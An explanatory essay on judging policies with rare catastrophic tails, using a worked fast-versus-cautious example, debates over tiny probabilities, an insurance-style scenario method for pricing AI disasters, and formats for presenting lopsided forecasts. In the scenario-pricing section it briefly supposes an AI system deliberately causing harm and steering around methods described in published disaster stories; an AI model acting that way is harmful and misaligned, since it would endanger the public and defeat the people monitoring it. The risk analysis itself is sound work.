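The fast policy looks clearly better on a chart that leaves out the disaster, because its ordinary and best outcomes are both better and its best outcome is four times as likely. A forecaster could leave the disaster out without meaning to hide anything, because it is too unlikely to affect the 10th percentile. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 10, 10 and 100 for the fast policy and 6, 6 and 6 for the cautious one.

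The expected values are

fast: 0.78 × 10 + 0.20 × 100 − 0.02L = 27.8 − 0.02L

cautious: 0.945 × 6 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.005L = 8.67 − 0.005L

The fast policy is 19.13 units ahead before we count the loss from the disaster, L, but it raises the probability of that disaster by 1.5 percentage points. The cautious policy therefore has the higher expected value when L exceeds 19.13 / 0.015, or about 1,275. Two officials could agree on every probability and gain in the table and still choose different policies because they disagree about L, which the chart doesn't show.

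Whether L exceeds the threshold of 1,275 depends on the unit. If a unit is 1% of a year's consumption per person, the threshold is about 13 years' consumption. Jones valued a life at about 180 years' consumption, which would make L about 18,000 if everyone died. The cautious policy is then much better than the fast one, but its expected value is also negative, so the government should reject both if it can do so safely. If a unit is a whole year's consumption, L is only 180 and the fast policy is better.

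### Rules that give the tail more weight

*Expected shortfall* is the average result in the worst few per cent of cases. In the worst 5% of cases, the fast policy has a disaster two times in five and gains 10 otherwise, for an average of 6 − 0.4L. The cautious policy's average is 5.4 − 0.1L, which is higher whenever L exceeds 2, a loss smaller than either policy's ordinary gain. Expected shortfall favours caution this strongly because it ignores everything outside the worst 5%, including the fast policy's 20% chance of gaining 100. A bank that already has a profit target can sensibly use it to limit losses, but a government that used it alone would reject almost any risky improvement. Giving equal weight to the expected value and the expected shortfall raises the threshold for L to about 63.

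*Minimax regret* uses no probabilities. A policy's regret is how much worse off it leaves the government than the other policy would have, and the government picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smaller. Suppose that speed ends in disaster whenever caution does, and that caution gains 6 whenever it alone avoids disaster. The largest regret from speed is then L + 6. The largest regret from caution is 94, because in some futures speed would have gained 100 and caution only 6. The government therefore chooses caution when L exceeds 88.

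This rule suits someone who has no idea how likely a disaster is, but the threshold would still be 88 if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. The rule's choice can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose L is 500, so the rule favors caution. Now add a reckless policy that gains 1,000 in the futures where speed gains 100, and loses 2,000 in all others. The largest regret from caution rises to 994 and the largest regret from speed rises to 900, so the rule now favors speed.

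| Rule | Caution wins when L exceeds |
|---|---|
| Compare the charts without the disaster | Never |
| Expected value | 1,275 |
| Minimax regret | 88 |
| Expected value and expected shortfall, weighted equally | 63 |
| Expected shortfall in the worst 5% of cases | 2 |

Some people would give extra weight to irreversible losses. Counting L double, for example, halves the expected-value threshold to about 638. Any such multiplier is arbitrary. What economists call the *option value* of waiting is a less arbitrary reason to treat irreversible losses differently. A government that waits can still go ahead later, but it can't undo a disaster it has caused by going ahead.

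Suppose that delaying the fast policy would lose the government 5 units, and that research during the delay would detect three out of four coming disasters in time to cancel the policy, for a gain of 0. The chance of disaster falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the expected value becomes 22.8 − 0.005L. Delay beats going ahead at once when L exceeds about 333, and it beats the cautious policy for any L. If L is 1,000, the expected values are 17.8 for delay, 7.8 for speed and 3.7 for caution, so the option to wait adds 10 units. If the research detected nothing, or a rival country went ahead anyway, the government would lose 5 units and gain nothing from the delay.

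### Whether tiny probabilities should count

If L is large enough, caution has the higher expected value even when speed adds only a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster. Philosophers call the view that such small probabilities should decide the matter *fanaticism*, and many people think it must be wrong. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has perhaps a one in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value, and Wilkinson admits to finding this counterintuitive.

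The simplest approach is to ignore very small probabilities. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, by Bradley Monton, argues for treating them as zero regardless of the stakes, because maximizing expected utility can make ruin almost certain.

The two policies show how hard it is to do this consistently. If the government ignores every outcome with less than a 1% chance, it drops the disaster from the cautious policy but keeps it in the fast one, and the threshold for L falls from 1,275 to about 950. But if an analyst divides the fast policy's disaster into four types with a 0.5% chance each, the government ignores the disaster under both policies and prefers the fast one however large L is. A scenario writer could therefore reverse the decision by describing the same risk in more detail.

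The government could instead ignore the best 1% and the worst 1% of each policy's outcomes, which is called tail discounting. Dividing up the disaster then makes no difference. But this rule removes half of the fast policy's risk and all of the cautious policy's, and it raises the threshold to about 1,880, whereas the previous rule, which also used a 1% cutoff, lowered it.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that these rules also miss most of the cases people care about. A voter's candidate might already have a 50% chance of winning, which her vote raises very slightly, rather than facing certain defeat without it. Someone who works to prevent extinction is usually in the same position. Tail discounting ignores small probabilities at the extremes, so it has no effect on the choice to reduce a 50% risk to 49.999%.

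A rule that ignored small *changes* in probability would cover these cases, but Tarsney proves that it produces circular preferences. Suppose a woman always accepts a sure gain of one unit in exchange for a 1% risk of a much larger loss. She will receive 101 units whichever of 100 numbered balls is drawn from an urn. Someone offers her one more unit whatever happens, in return for 101 units if ball 1 is drawn. She accepts, then accepts the same offer for each of the other balls. After 100 trades she has gained 100 units and lost 101, so she will receive 100 units instead of 101 whichever ball is drawn, although she thought every trade was an improvement.

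Someone who ignores only risks below one in 10^15 would need to make at least 10^15 trades before those risks could add up to a certain loss, so ignoring them might never matter to her. Ignoring 1% risks could matter to a society, because accepting 100 independent risks of that size gives it a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of ignoring small probabilities either brings back fanatical verdicts or produces circular preferences. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory must have one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless and recommend giving up any sure gain for a tiny chance of something enormous. It can be timid and recommend passing up unlimited gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

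None of this proves that fanaticism is right. Tarsney thinks people who dislike it should deny that reason always requires a choice either way. They could then turn down most long shots, as long as they remember their earlier choices and refuse the trade that would complete the circle. Tarsney's earlier paper *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) looks for a principled line between ordinary risks and extreme long shots. It relies on *stochastic dominance*, where one option gives at least as good a chance as the other of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney argues that when people are already very uncertain about how the world will go, the option with the higher expected value often dominates too, but generally not when its whole advantage comes from a minuscule probability.

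#### How small the AI probabilities are

The most direct reply is that the risks from AI aren't tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that people should be wary of a 10^−20 chance of an astronomical payoff, but notes that most people who work on AI safety think they are reducing risks of perhaps one in ten or one in 100. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people can reason fairly well about a chance of one in 100, or even one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. By that standard, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 is large enough to reason about. But a single donor or researcher may change that chance by only a billionth, in which case Tarsney's argument about small changes applies to them.

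Intuition is a poor guide even to probabilities as high as 1%. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a safe one, and in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Other people give small risks too much weight. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) describes experiments in 1998 and 2009 that offered people a reward for taking one pill from a stack that contained one deadly pill. Some refused no matter how large the stack was. Expected-utility calculations can't justify that refusal, because a large enough stack always makes the gamble worthwhile, however much a person values her life.

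#### When nobody knows the probability

A probability estimate can be unreliable without being small. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises this problem for AI, and notes that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends treating some very small probabilities as zero, because evidence often can't distinguish one extremely unlikely outcome from another.

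This is a better argument than saying that small numbers don't matter, but it doesn't apply to every number that experts dispute. Suppose the government can't tell whether speed adds 0.1 or 2.9 percentage points to the risk, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is still 1.5 points, so the threshold for L is still 1,275. Someone who refuses to average can test the whole range instead. If the added risk could be anywhere from 0.15 to 3 points, the threshold runs from about 640 to about 12,750. A government that thinks L is 18,000 should choose caution at any added risk in that range, and one that thinks L is 500 should choose speed. The dispute about the probability affects the decision only if L is between the two thresholds, and that is where the government would gain most from better evidence.

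### Pricing invented disasters

To use any of these rules, a government needs to estimate how much damage a disaster would do, even if no such disaster has ever happened. For every rule except minimax regret, it also needs to estimate the disaster's probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate both. The method is modelled on a US Treasury exercise for terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The exercise specifies the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the time of day. No such attack has happened, but insurers can look up which buildings they cover in the area.

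Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in repeated rounds:

1. An agency writes a detailed story in which AI causes or contributes to a disaster. One of their examples is a terrorist who uses AI to make a nerve agent and attacks the New York subway.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The agency combines these estimates with estimates for events that have actually happened.
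4. It publishes the story and the revised total, and writes another story.

The aim is to think of events that nobody has imagined yet. People tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

In this model, total losses follow a *jump process*. They usually drift gradually, with small random movements, but occasionally jump because of a catastrophe. If a type of catastrophe happens on average λ times a year and costs ξ on average, its expected yearly cost is λ × ξ, and the expected costs of different types add up. The figures below are invented.

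| Event | Frequency | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded AI failures | 2 a year | $0.1 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Story: a fault in a shared AI model stops payments | 1 in 200 years | $50 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Story: an AI-assisted attack shuts down power grids | 1 in 1,000 years | $400 billion | $0.40 billion |

An analyst who uses only recorded events would estimate a loss of $0.2 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $0.85 billion total. The analyst would miss an even larger share of the uncertainty, because the power-grid story accounts for about 93% of the variance in yearly losses if each type of event always costs its average.

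The total in the example also depends heavily on one underwriter's guess, since doubling the frequency of the power-grid attack would raise it by almost half. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but they assume in their main calculation that the errors average zero. That is a strong assumption when nobody can check the estimates, and when the public's estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on how researchers asked. The model also requires a finite average loss, so it would not work for a tail like the one Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events, with an alpha of 0.74, unless something capped the losses.

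Detail creates a further difficulty, because the exact Atlanta bombing, at that corner and hour, has almost no chance of happening. Underwriters therefore have to decide how wide a class of events each story represents. Nobody has experience pricing the end of civilisation, though insurers may be good at judging how often payment systems fail.

Carpenter and colleagues consider what would happen if the storytellers were too anxious. They think it helps to have different people write the stories and estimate their frequency, because sceptical underwriters can give a frightening story a frequency close to zero. If the underwriters are anxious too, one inflated estimate could push a regulator into banning a technology. They warn that imagining the end of the world should not by itself justify the strictest regulation, and that their calculations assume a risk-neutral policymaker. Their model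 also treats catastrophes as independent, although one attack can lead to others. An AI system trying to cause harm could also avoid the methods described in published stories.

Nobody has yet run the whole process for AI, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it. Its most practical benefit may not require accurate probabilities, because a good story includes at least one step at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, for example, security agencies could monitor laboratories after an AI company reported a suspicious request.

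### Ways to show a lopsided forecast

Suppose that L is 2,000. Forecasters could summarize the two policies in several ways:

| Format | Fast policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | 10, 10, 100 | 6, 6, 6 |
| 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles | −2,000, 10, 100 | 6, 6, 60 |
| Median and mean | 10 and −12.2 | 6 and −1.3 |
| Median, with the disaster on a separate line | 10; 2% chance of losing 2,000 | 6; 0.5% chance of losing 2,000 |

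**Unequal bands** let the good side of a forecast extend further than the bad side, or the reverse. They are the right choice when the skew is in the middle 80% or 90% of the distribution, as it was in many of the Bank of England's fan charts, but they are a poor way to show rare disasters. In the example, the band from the 10th to the 90th percentile leaves out the disaster under both policies. The band from the 1st to the 99th includes it for the fast policy but not for the cautious one, which makes the cautious policy look completely safe.

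**Showing the mean beside the median** lets readers see at once that outcomes outside the typical case matter. Here, both medians are positive and both means are negative. But the mean depends heavily on L and on the probability of disaster, and readers can't see either. It may also be infinite or change a great deal with small changes in assumptions. Publishing percentiles with the mean would come closer to showing the whole distribution, which Bates prefers. For example, an estimate by the economist Simon Dietz of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide had a mean of about $445, a 5th percentile of $21 and a 95th of $1,862, a spread that readers couldn't see from any one of these numbers.

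**Giving the disaster its own line**, with a probability and a size, is the only format in the table that shows readers how likely the disaster is under each policy and lets them replace L with their own figure. To calculate the expected values, they would also need a line for the best outcome, such as the fast policy's 20% chance of gaining 100. The forecaster has to state a probability she may not trust, but she can give a range, such as 0.2% to 4%. For losses without a natural limit, the line should also give the chance of losing ten or 100 times as much, because a single threshold gives little information about the losses beyond it.

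Event-based labels would replace "optimistic" and "pessimistic" with names such as "AI doubles research output" or "an AI system disables the power grid". Readers could then disagree about whether an event is good without misunderstanding the forecast. For example, Convergence Analysis describes Anthropic's "pessimistic" scenario as one in which making AI safe turns out to be impossible and the company's most useful work is to demonstrate this to others. "Safety methods fail" would be a clearer label. However, specific names can make an event seem more likely than it is.

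**Using more than three cases** keeps readers from picking the middle one only if there is no obvious middle. The number of cases also grows quickly as variables are added. Convergence Analysis combines Anthropic's three levels of safety difficulty with Korinek's three arrival dates to get nine scenarios. A study of EU competition law with five variables had 486 possible combinations, so it examined each variable separately. Examining variables separately misses effects that appear only in combination, such as the link between the best arrival date and the difficulty of safety. Another group used experts' forecasts and a computer program to reduce more than 15 million combinations to four. That method looks for clusters of expert opinion, so it is likely to discard the rare combinations that make up the tail.

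Researchers have tested some of these ideas, but not on AI forecasts. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended marking the mean on graphs based on their experiment, and other experiments covered number formats and people's tendency to choose the middle option. The evidence for the Bank's fan chart comes from decades of use rather than a controlled experiment. The case for a separate disaster line and for labels based on events rests mainly on argument and on the practice of bodies such as the IPCC.

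For a forecast like the one in the example, the best starting point is a median with separate lines for the disaster and the best outcome. Forecasters can add unequal bands if the rest of the distribution is skewed. They can also add the mean if they publish the assumptions behind it.

### What advisers owe

Policymakers usually see only what their advisers choose to show them, so the choice of format is partly an ethical one. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) argues that scientists who advise governments have a duty to state their uncertainty honestly and a duty to consider the consequences of being wrong. The second duty comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who pointed out that a scientist should demand stronger evidence that a batch of drugs is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

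Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report their probabilities and let the decision-maker apply her own values. Frank answers that scientists make many choices before they have a probability to report, such as which curve to fit, and that policymakers may not be able to interpret a full account of those choices. If the evidence allows both a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed model of climate damage, Frank agrees with Weitzman that economists should use the fat-tailed one, because wrongly using it would do less harm than wrongly using the thin-tailed one.

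Frank says the weakest link in this argument is that it treats models as either acceptable or not. The fat-tailed model might be acceptable but less credible than its rival, and it is unclear how much credibility an adviser should give up for caution. The calculation also needs a finite value for civilisation, and Frank doubts that anyone can choose one without being somewhat arbitrary. Weitzman suggested that economists might help most by openly admitting that such an estimate could be "arbitrarily inaccurate", depending on what they assume about the tail.

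Frank's preference for the fat-tailed model is harder to apply to AI, because too much caution could also be very harmful if it delayed medical advances. The duty of honesty applies more easily, and it covers both tails. An adviser who described the 2% disaster in detail but left out the 20% chance of gaining 100 would mislead the government as badly as one who did the reverse.

Advisers also worry about how readers will react. A prominent disaster line might frighten some into rejecting a policy however small the probability of disaster, like the people who refused the pill however large the stack. Others might become numb after repeated warnings, or treat 2% as zero, like the people who refused to insure. Frank notes that a scientist may feel obliged to play down uncertainty when cynical politicians would use it as an excuse to delay, but that doing so could amount to manipulation.

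No experiment has shown how large these reactions would be for AI forecasts, so they are a reason to test the wording of the disaster line before publishing it, but only a weak reason to leave it out. One promising version would state what the decision changes, such as "The cautious policy cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%, and gives up about 19 units of expected gain." From this, an official can learn more than from "2% chance of disaster" alone, because she can see how far she can reduce the risk and what she would give up to do it.
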